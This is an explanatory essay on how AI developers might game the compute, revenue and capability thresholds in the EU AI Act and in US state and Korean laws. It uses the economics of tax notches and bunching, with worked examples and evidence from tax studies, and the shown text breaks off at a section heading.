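# How AI developers can game numerical thresholds for release and regulation

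## Which numerical lines do AI developers face, and what follows from crossing one?

Governments and AI companies both use numbers to decide which AI models need special care. A law may exempt a model until the computation used to develop it passes a fixed total. A company may promise to guard a model more closely once it reaches a set level of ability at a dangerous task. The fixed value is called a threshold, or line, and the measured quantity is called an indicator. Indicators stand in for how much harm a model could do, which is much harder to observe, and they can misrepresent it. A developer games a threshold by changing the measured number to avoid a duty while the risk stays about the same.

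### The quantities

Most of the legal lines sit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip. The laws care about the total.) A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. The text arrives in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameter should change. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, then,

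training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, a little more than Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, takes about 10^23 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^25, and one with a trillion needs about 10^26. Lawmakers have picked these three totals as thresholds. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much compute, from 12 developers, and the count must have grown since.

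An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot withdraw it after release. A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually a dangerous one such as helping a novice make a pathogen, at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Compute can be added up from records, but capabilities have to be tested, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to elicit them.

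### The lines in law

The United States set an early compute line in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of the models of concern also included a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same 10^26 figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

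New York and Illinois then adopted California's definitions. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

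The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets a lower line of 10^25, which is still in the official text as consolidated to July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The Korean line of 10^26 comes from a ministry notice described in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, so the line is very probably in force in that form.

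In December 2026 the lines stand as follows.

| Law | Indicator | Value | Who is covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | Parameters | At least 1 billion, with a large training set | Developers offering models in the EU | A sign that the model is general-purpose; no duty by itself |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | Training compute and type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Developers offering models in the EU | The model normally counts as general-purpose: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
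| EU guidelines of July 2025 | Compute spent on modifying another company's model | More than a third of the original training compute | Companies that modify the model | The modifier normally takes on a developer's duties for the modified model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers of general-purpose models | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
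| California SB 53 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | "Frontier developers" | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| California SB 53 | Annual revenue, on top of the compute test | More than $500 million | "Large frontier developers" | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use |
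| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Compute and revenue | As in California | As in California | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois act (from January 1, 2027) | Compute and revenue | As in California | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement; from 2028 a safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
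| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | Operators of "high-performance AI" | Risk management plan and user protection measures |

The European thresholds are less rigid than they look. The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The figure converts recital 98, an explanatory passage about a billion parameters, into a single total that reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with the consultation draft, which set the figure ten times lower, at 10^22. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes one that can only transcribe speech, even at 10^24 FLOP, but includes an unusually versatile model below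 10^23.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on the safeguards it has put around the model. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a good chance of avoiding the duties, but no guarantee.

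The two-week notification period can start before training does. Companies budget their compute in advance, so the guidelines expect an estimate before the main training run begins, and the period starts once the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. Hiding a crossing doesn't delay the developer's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition, regardless of when the Commission finds out.

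The American state laws differ in that they combine two indicators. Compute above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer. Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, makes it a large one, and most of the burden depends on this revenue test. In the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a model over the compute line and $400 million in sales must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but that section does not apply to it if it fails to do so. New York's bill originally had another financial test, compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses only the same two tests as California.

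Authorities in the EU and California also receive different information. A developer that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe the method behind it. California's transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a compute figure. In the first instance, the developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. California may revisit this. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of the definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. Under the statute, the department must consider how easily outsiders could verify who is covered.

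### What crossing costs

A developer that crosses a line and complies has to spend staff time, do more testing and accept more exposure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting among the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The developer has to keep assessing the model for as long as it is on the market. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of running the office that oversees them.

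The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. Every year, large developers must hire an auditor in which they have no financial interest, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it.

How much of this is new work depends on the company. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, crossing a state threshold adds deadlines and legal liability to work they already do. A company that reaches 10^26 operations for the first time, with little or no safety team, has more new work to do.

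The fines vary enormously:

- **EU:** Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as Orrick sets out.
- **US states:** California's ceiling is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the technology vendor Carahsoft gives the same pair of figures for Illinois.
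- **South Korea:** AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, with no fines before January 22, 2027. The ministry can already order a company to suspend a service that it judges a safety threat, which would hurt far more.

A company with $10 billion in revenue faces a maximum fine of $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If developers cared only about fines, they would probably watch the European threshold and mostly ignore the others.

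### Why open-weight developers have more to lose at 10^25

The AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork. They need not keep technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content. The exemptions end once the model counts as a systemic risk, so an open developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the exempted paperwork and the systemic-risk duties at the same time, whereas a closed developer adds only the systemic-risk duties.

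The paperwork is cheap compared with a training run costing tens of millions of euros. The duty to keep mitigating risk over the model's whole life is probably the heavier burden. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can add a filter after release, but nobody can add one to the copies of a model whose weights are public, so the developer of an open model has to get its safeguards right before release.

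The European Commission limits the exemption to models whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them without paying, so publishing the weights is not enough. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of monthly users. Meta's Llama licences have such a clause at 700 million users, so they seem to fail. The extra incentive to stay under 10^25 is therefore much weaker for developers who publish weights under more restrictive licences.

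### The lines companies set for themselves

The large developers have also written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced graded AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and attaches security requirements to them. According to Rijo, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold.

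Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reached the "High" threshold in any area could not be released until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. A model that reached "Critical" needed safeguards while still in development. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as High in biology and released it with the added protections. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the result, and a less cautious company could have decided from the same evidence that the model fell below High.

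These private lines now have some legal weight. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and they can be fined if they break their own framework. They still choose where to set the thresholds, and they may change the framework as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies have much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies check their claims. But the design gives a company a reason to write thresholds that are vague or too high for its next model to reach.

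A developer can stay on the less restrictive side of any of these lines in three ways. First, it can do less, such as training with fewer operations. This is gaming only if the model ends up about as capable as it would have been otherwise; if it is weaker, the risk has fallen too. Second, it can count differently, leaving the model unchanged but excluding some operations, parameters or revenue from the total. Third, it can report selectively, which works best for capability thresholds. The developer can choose easier tests, put little effort into eliciting the model's best performance, and publish the low result.

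## When does it pay to stay just under a line?

Doing less, counting differently and reporting selectively each have a downside for the developer, whether a weaker model, lawyers' time or the risk of getting caught. A developer that cares only about money accepts that downside when crossing the line would cost it more. Economists worked out this trade-off for taxes, and their theory applies to AI with few changes.

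### Notches and kinks

The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) describes a hypothetical 10% income tax that applies only to people earning $100,000 or more, but applies to everything they earn. Somebody whose income rises from $99,999.99 to $100,000 then owes $10,000 because of one extra cent. Economists call such a jump in the total burden a notch. If the tax applied only to income above $100,000, the next dollar would cost ten cents, and few people would go out of their way to avoid earning it. This is a kink, where the charge on each further unit changes at the line but the total burden doesn't jump.

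Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* distinguishes pure notches, which add a fixed sum at the line, from proportional notches like Shaviro's, which apply a higher rate to the whole amount. The AI lines are close to pure notches, because the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP hardly grow if a developer uses 3 × 10^25.

Under Shaviro's tax, a person who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, which is less than someone earning a cent under $100,000 keeps. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's income tax, which had many such notches. They call the range just above a notch a region of strictly dominated choice, because anyone in it could work less and still take home more. Take a line at income z, where the tax rate on all income rises from t to t + Δt and a fixed charge F comes on top. The width of the dominated region is then

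(F + Δt × z) / (1 − t − Δt).

For Shaviro's tax this gives a width of $10,000 / 0.9, so the dominated region runs from $100,000 to about $111,100. A kink has no dominated region. People who never adjust their work to the tax rate would ignore a kink, but even they would be better off moving below a notch.

Many people stay in the dominated region anyway. The published version of the Pakistani study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), uses these people to measure frictions such as inattention and the cost of switching. In Britain, *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) found that fewer than a quarter of employees bunched below a notch even where doing so would have given them more money and more leisure. A company that budgets its compute months ahead and employs lawyers to read the rules probably faces much less friction than a salaried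 employee.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A developer gains V = $50 million from each doubling of training compute and pays a constant price p per operation. Crossing the line, at T operations, costs it K = $20 million, however far past the line it goes.

Each doubling brings in the same $50 million but costs twice as much as the one before, so at some point the developer stops. Its profit from a model trained with C operations, leaving aside the rule and any fixed costs, is

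profit = (V / ln 2) × ln C − pC,

where dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts natural logarithms into doublings. Profit peaks where one more operation earns exactly what it costs, at V / (C ln 2) = p. The best plan is therefore C = V / (p ln 2), and the compute bill comes to V / ln 2, or $72 million, whatever the price per operation.

Call this best plan r times T, with r above 1. Once the rule is in force, only two plans are worth comparing. The developer can carry on at rT and pay K, since a fixed charge doesn't change the best size above the line. Or it can stop at T, since profit is still rising up to that point and stopping any earlier would waste money. Stopping at T gives up (V / ln 2) × ln r in value and saves (V / ln 2) × (1 − 1/r) in compute. The developer stays under the line when K is larger than the difference:

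K > (V / ln 2) × (ln r − 1 + 1/r).

| Best plan without the rule | Value given up by stopping at T | Compute saved | Net cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × T | $6.9 million | $6.6 million | $0.3 million |
| 1.5 × T | $29 million | $24 million | $5 million |
| 2 × T | $50 million | $36 million | $14 million |
| 2.34 × T | $61 million | $41 million | $20 million |
| 3 × T | $79 million | $48 million | $31 million |

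The two sides are equal when r is about 2.3. If T is 10^25 FLOP, a developer that would have trained with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP stops at 10^25, while one that would have used 3 × 10^25 still does so and pays the cost of crossing the threshold.

A $20 million charge can make a company give up more than half of its planned compute because the last operations before the optimum add barely more value than they cost. The profit curve is almost flat near its peak, so cutting the plan by 10% loses almost no profit. For a small gap x = r − 1, the net cost of stopping at the line is roughly (V / ln 2) × x²/2, so halving the gap cuts that cost to about a quarter.

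The dominated region, where the larger model's added value wouldn't cover K even if the extra compute were free, is much narrower than the range that empties out. It ends at 1.32 times T (2 to the power K/V). Between 1.32T and 2.3T, the added value would cover K, and the developer holds back only because the extra compute also costs money. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) describes the same structure for a lump-sum tax, with an interval above the line that nobody chooses, ending at the type who is indifferent between crossing and stopping.

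The decision depends on K relative to V. A leading company that gains $1 billion from each doubling would change its plans to avoid a $20 million burden only if they were less than about 19% above the line. Smaller developers and followers therefore have the most reason to stop short. K is higher for open-weight developers that lose their exemptions at 10^25 FLOP. If it were $40 million in the original example, the cut-off would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 times the line.

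A developer that is indifferent between crossing the line and staying under it gains almost nothing by stopping short, but the regulator loses oversight of its model. A slightly heavier regulatory burden can therefore remove several large models from oversight. In *Malas notches*, Lockwood (2020) makes a similar point about tax, that a change in rates has a first-order effect on revenue when it alters how many people bunch at a notch.

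Staying under the line may only delay crossing it. If the price of compute halves, the best plan doubles in size while the cut-off stays at 2.3T, so a developer that wanted 1.5T last year now wants 3T and crosses. But a firm that holds back may also start the next year smaller than it otherwise would have. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish payroll-tax notch and estimated that it left 18% fewer firms above the line, including fewer firms at more than eight times the threshold size. The effect would probably be weaker for AI developers as long as investors, rather than profits from the last model, pay for the next one.

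### Real and reporting responses

So far the developer has stayed under the line only by training with less compute, which economists call a real response. Changing the count or the declaration instead is a reporting response. Jerusalem's property tax used to charge a higher rate per square metre on the whole of any flat above 120 square metres. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) mentions stories of people who bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them, so that they had one large flat but were taxed as if they had two small ones.

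Regulators concerned with harm need to know whether a developer got under the line by using less compute or only by counting it differently. Using less compute normally weakens the model, but a recount leaves the same model without the safeguards.

Suppose the developer in the example could also pay lawyers and engineers $5 million, again an invented figure, to arrange the count so that any model comes out under T. A developer whose best plan is 1.2T will still train less, because that costs only about $1 million. Above roughly 1.5T, rearranging the count is cheaper. Unlike training less, it remains worthwhile above 2.3T, so as long as it costs less than K, a developer planning 5T or 10T will do it too. In practice a bigger gap is presumably harder to explain away, which sets some limit. Still, developers would rather recount than shrink their larger models, where the regulator has the most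 to lose.

Slemrod has proposed that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, then by changing the accounting, and least readily by changing what they actually do. The AI Act also allows a response through timing, because a general-purpose model already on the market before August 2025 has two extra years to comply.

It is hard to tell real changes in behavior from false reporting. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, used a rule under which Pakistani companies pay either a tax on profits or a much lower tax on turnover, whichever is more. Waseem explains the reasoning in detail in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. Where the two taxes are equal, the reward for producing a little more barely changes, but the reward for inflating costs vanishes, because costs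 don't reduce a turnover tax. Companies bunched heavily at that point, and only false reporting could plausibly explain so much bunching. For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared declared incomes with the wages that employers had reported, and attributed about two-thirds of the response to real changes. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's own total with a cloud provider's records, if it had them.

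A developer can game a threshold without misreporting anything, by changing what it builds. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars far more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers introduced a panel truck with windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. Buyers got something close to a car at a truck's tax rate. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe techniques that could similarly keep a capable AI model under a training compute threshold, such as training it with help from an existing model, or using more compute to run the model and less to train it. How much capability a developer can keep this way is an empirical question. If it can keep most of it, even a perfect audit of the training logs would find nothing wrong.

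### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in 1975, while writing about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, omits that the link between the measure and what it stands for is what breaks.

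Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for danger because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable and so, if misused, more dangerous. In the worked example, this link holds if every developer between T and 2.3T simply trains less. Models pile up at the line, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is about as capable as it would have been without the rule. The link fails if developers recount instead, because some of the models declared at 10^25 took two or three times as many operations to train, and the declared figure understates what they can do. It also fails if developers swap training compute for something else, because the figure is then accurate but still understates what the models can do. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, raised this problem when she objected that a FLOP threshold rewards developers for fitting models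 under it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

The damage is also limited to compute figures just below the threshold, where the regulator most needs to trust them. A developer planning a model at a hundredth of the threshold has no reason to distort its count, so compute remains as good a guide for such models as before.

### Reasons to cross anyway

Crossing the line may also bring a benefit, because investors and recruits might take a model above 10^26 operations as proof that its developer is among the leaders. If that recognition is worth S, the incentive to stay under falls to K − S, and if S exceeds K, developers slightly below the line have a reason to train a bit more and cross it. Kleven and Waseem describe the same reversal at notches where the tax falls, with people bunching by moving up from below. But few customers know how many operations went into a model. Recognition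 probably comes far more from what the model can do, so a developer that stays under the line without losing capability would keep most of the recognition.

The delayed benefits of training a larger model, such as experience in running big training jobs, weaken the incentive to stay just under a threshold but don't remove it. Waseem shows this for workers whose higher earnings today raise their wages later. Those gains grow gradually, but the tax jumps at the threshold, so there is always a range just above it where workers would be better off earning slightly less.

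Penalties for false statements deter only reporting responses, and their strength varies widely between jurisdictions. If a company with $10 billion in revenue saves $20 million with a false compute count, a 7% chance of paying the maximum European fine of $300 million cancels the gain. California's penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the same company even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could charge many violations at once or the scandal drove customers away. California's transparency report also requires no compute figure, so a developer that counts in its own favour need not put a false number in writing.

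Some customers prefer a regulated supplier. In Britain, some firms register for value-added tax while their sales are still below the compulsory threshold. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, studies this choice alongside bunching. Registration lets a firm reclaim the tax on its purchases, and its business customers can usually reclaim the tax it charges them. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might likewise value the evaluations and incident reporting that come with regulated status. But a developer can supply much of that voluntarily without taking on the legal liability.

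The European Commission's power to designate a model below the line directly reduces K. If a developer expects a 50% chance of designation, staying under saves it only $10 million on average, and the cut-off in the example falls from 2.3 to about 1.8. The power is weakest when every model faces the same chance of designation. Because the Commission judges capabilities and impact, the most exposed models are those that kept their abilities while their compute count went down. Designation therefore mainly affects developers that game the threshold and spares those that actually built weaker models. How much it deters gaming depends on whether the Commission learns enough about models below the line to use the power.

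### A yardstick for gameability

The example points to four things to ask about any indicator.

1. How cheaply can a developer move the number without moving the risk? If every reduction in the number makes the model correspondingly less dangerous, a developer can avoid the duty but cannot game it.
2. How much discretion does the developer have in measuring it? Vague rules about what to include make a reporting response cheap, and often legal.
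3. Can an outsider check it? A penalty deters only as far as someone can discover the false number, from invoices, chip records or a test run on the model itself.
4. How much hangs on the line? The burden of crossing, set against the value of a bigger or better model, decides how far above the line developers will still find it worth the trouble.

A bad answer to any one of the first three questions makes an indicator vulnerable. Even a perfectly checkable number is little use if developers can easily lower it without reducing the danger. The same is true of a number that closely tracks risk if developers can report whatever they like. Developers also have little reason to game an indicator when the stakes are low. The AI Act's figure of one billion parameters triggers no duty by itself, so a developer would gain very little by manipulating it, however easy that might be.

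## What do firms do at tax and size thresholds?

Tax offices hold records on thousands or even millions of firms and people near a single threshold, while AI regulators have a few dozen models. Economists use these tax records to look for bunching, an excess of firms or people just on the favourable side of a threshold. In some cases they can also tell whether those firms or people really stayed small or only reported being small.

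### How to measure a bunch

Imagine a country that audits every firm with more than €10 million in revenue. An economist sorts the firms into narrow bands of revenue and counts each band. The next step is to fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts, leaving out the bands near the line. The curve then gives an estimate of how many firms those bands would hold if there were no audit rule. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

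| Revenue (€ million) | Firms counted | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4–9.6 | 206 | 206 | 0 |
| 9.6–9.8 | 230 | 203 | +27 |
| 9.8–10.0 | 293 | 200 | +93 |
| 10.0–10.2 | 137 | 197 | −60 |
| 10.2–10.4 | 154 | 194 | −40 |
| 10.4–10.6 | 171 | 191 | −20 |
| 10.6–10.8 | 188 | 188 | 0 |

The two bands just below the line hold 120 more firms than the curve predicts, and the three just above it hold 120 fewer. These totals match because the economist chooses the upper edge of the gap to make them equal. The bunch below the line is usually sharp, so its lower edge is easy to see on a graph, but the gap above the line fades out gradually. Waseem explains that he and Kleven, in their Pakistani study, moved the upper edge outwards in small steps and refitted the curve each time, until the gap was as big as the bunch. This method assumes that the missing firms all moved to just below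 the line, and that none closed or went underground.

Near the line, the curve predicts about 1,000 firms per €1 million of revenue, so 120 extra firms equal the number expected in the first €120,000 above it. Economists read €120,000 as the average cut in reported revenue among firms near the line, including those that did nothing. To allow for the firms that did nothing, they look at the dominated region, where any firm would gain by moving below the line. Suppose this region ends at €10.2 million. Of the 197 firms expected there, 137 (70%) remain. If only 30% of firms respond, the average cut among those that do is about €400,000.

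Thresholds tend to be round numbers, which people favor anyway. About 60% of Pakistan's self-employed taxpayers declared their income in whole thousands, so Waseem compares the bunching at each threshold with the bunching at equally round numbers where the tax doesn't change.

Changes in a threshold provide a better test of whether it causes bunching. For most Pakistani companies, the profit tax and the turnover tax were equal when profits were 1.43% of turnover, and companies bunched at that point. The bunching disappeared when the government dropped the turnover tax in 2008. In 2010, a higher turnover tax rate moved the point where the two taxes were equal to 2.86%, and the bunching moved with it.

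### People who declare their own income

The Earned Income Tax Credit is an American payment to low earners that grows with their earnings up to a point and then levels off. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at that point in US tax returns, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their employees' wages to the tax authority, whereas the self-employed mostly report their own income. The self-employed can also choose their hours more freely, so the contrast doesn't prove that they were lying, but Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. He also found bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, but not at any other income where the marginal tax rate changes.

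Pakistan's notches gave people a much stronger reason to respond. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax and an employee 5,000. Waseem reports that in about 4 million returns for 2006 to 2009, the bunch of self-employed people at the four notches studied most closely was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the smooth curve. The bunch of employees was only 0.3 to 0.8 times that height, although their notches were also smaller.

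Most people in the dominated regions still didn't move, including 51% to 86% of the self-employed, depending on the notch, and as many as 90% of employees. Many employees have contracts that fix their hours and pay, so they can't easily adjust their income in the short run. The self-employed had no employer reporting their income, so the study couldn't separate real changes in their income from false reporting.

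Pakistan also taxed a person's whole income more heavily if at least half of it came from self-employment. Many taxpayers reported a share below 50%, some of them well below it. A few reported exactly 50% and so owed the higher tax. Waseem suggests that they either didn't know their true share or didn't know that the higher tax applied at exactly 50%.

### A Spanish line that brings closer inspection

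Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm, and more experienced ones, but tax rates and paperwork are the same on both sides of the threshold. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to an AI threshold, because firms that stay below it mainly avoid oversight.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015), the working version of a study published in 2018, used the accounts that firms filed from 1995 to 2007. Firms near the threshold reported an average of €94,000 (about 1.6%) less revenue than they otherwise would have. Those that responded to the threshold cut their reported revenue by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000.

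To find out whether these firms had really sold less, the study looked at their spending on materials and wages. A firm that holds back production is more productive than others of its size, so it needs less of both per euro of revenue. If many such firms sat just below the line, both ratios would jump just above it. Wages did rise, from 10% of revenue to 11%, but materials fell from almost 80% to 78%. That fits firms below the line hiding sales, overstating their spending on materials and paying some wages off the books. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could rule out that the firms had only cut their real sales, but they didn't estimate how much of the response was false reporting.

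The bunching was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. In metal manufacturing and transport, for example, firms cut their reported revenue by €110,000 to €150,000 on average, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. A business customer keeps the invoice and claims the cost, so an auditor can trace the sale. Cash sales at a restaurant are harder to trace, so the restaurant has little to fear from extra auditors.

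In Pakistan, by contrast, retailers bunched more than other companies at the point where the turnover tax took over. The two findings are compatible because the rules changed different things. The Pakistani rule changed the reward for inventing costs, so the companies that could cheat most easily responded most. The Spanish threshold changed how closely the authorities checked firms, which mattered most to those whose cheating could be detected. By the same logic, a developer with something to hide has more reason to stay below an AI threshold that brings auditors with access to training logs than one that brings only a form.

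### The missing French firms

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this gap to estimate what the rules cost.

Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which each doubling in size divides the number of firms by roughly the same factor. This gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the French data for 1995 to 2007, the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. It then continues at a lower level, so there are fewer large firms than expected from the number of small ones. Garicano and colleagues interpret this lasting drop as the effect of a cost that grows with every worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimate the total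 loss at 3.4% of GDP given how rigid French wages are, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. In their main model, firms avoid the duties only by actually employing fewer people.

Later work casts doubt on this. The peak at 49 and the lasting drop appear in the headcounts that employers declare on tax forms, but according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, neither appears when researchers calculate each firm's size from its workers' individual social security records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, conclude that a significant proportion of companies deliberately declare too few employees. Whether a company complies with the rules on staff representation and profit-sharing seems to depend on the headcount it declares rather than its real size, so companies can apparently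 avoid those rules by under-reporting.

IPP, which published the brief by Garicano and colleagues, warns in *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* against studies that assume firms fully comply with the rules that start at 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues did check that their results held when they allowed for some evasion. But they infer the 2.3% mainly from the lasting drop, and if false declarations largely explain that drop, the true economic cost is probably a good deal smaller.

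Under-reporting headcount would harm French workers but not French GDP, since a firm with 60 employees that declares 49 loses no output but has no works council. An AI regulator would lose out in the same way as the workers, because developers who under-declare their compute would still supply large models, but without the safeguards.

A firm can also get under a size threshold by splitting itself up on paper. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found that British firms bunch below the sales threshold for value-added tax, but bunching alone doesn't show whether firms sold less or underreported their sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite more specific evidence from Japan, a 2009 study by Onji that found signs of firms posing as several smaller ones to escape compulsory registration for the tax. California's $500 million revenue test for AI developers counts affiliates, which should make it much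 harder to avoid by splitting.

### Lines that firms ignore

In 2011 Norway began letting companies skip an audit if they had no more than NOK 5 million in revenue, NOK 20 million in assets and 10 employees. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023), in *Adults in the room?*, plotted companies' revenue before and after the change and saw no bunching below NOK 5 million. They judged this by eye from a sample of 2,866 companies, so they could have missed a small amount of bunching.

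The most likely reason is that the saving was small. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen cite an estimate of about NOK 14,000 a year, which is under 0.3% of revenue for a firm at the threshold. Many firms also didn't want the exemption. The study's sample sizes imply that firms small enough to skip the audit did so only about 38% of the time. Skipping it required a two-thirds shareholder vote, and audited accounts can help a firm borrow. In Britain, firms that kept the audit after it became optional got better credit ratings, according to research they describe.

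The audits did change how firms behaved. Firms that dropped them paid out NOK 35,000 to 85,000 more in dividends, far more than the audit fee. So a duty can matter a good deal to outsiders, such as lenders and suppliers, even when firms won't rearrange their accounts to avoid it.

In Spain, too, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at the revenue limit below which small firms could get a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. They call this remarkable, given how strongly firms avoided crossing the revenue line for closer tax inspection. The sums involved explain at least part of the difference. A firm with €6 million in revenue and the typical taxable profit of 5% would save at most €15,000 a year from the lower rate. Firms above the inspection line reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue. If closer inspection accounts for the extra point, it costs the same firm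 around €20,000 in corporate tax, and more in value-added and payroll taxes. The limit for the lower rate also kept changing, from €1.5 million in 1995 to €8 million in 2007, while the inspection line stayed the same.

### What a bunch cannot show

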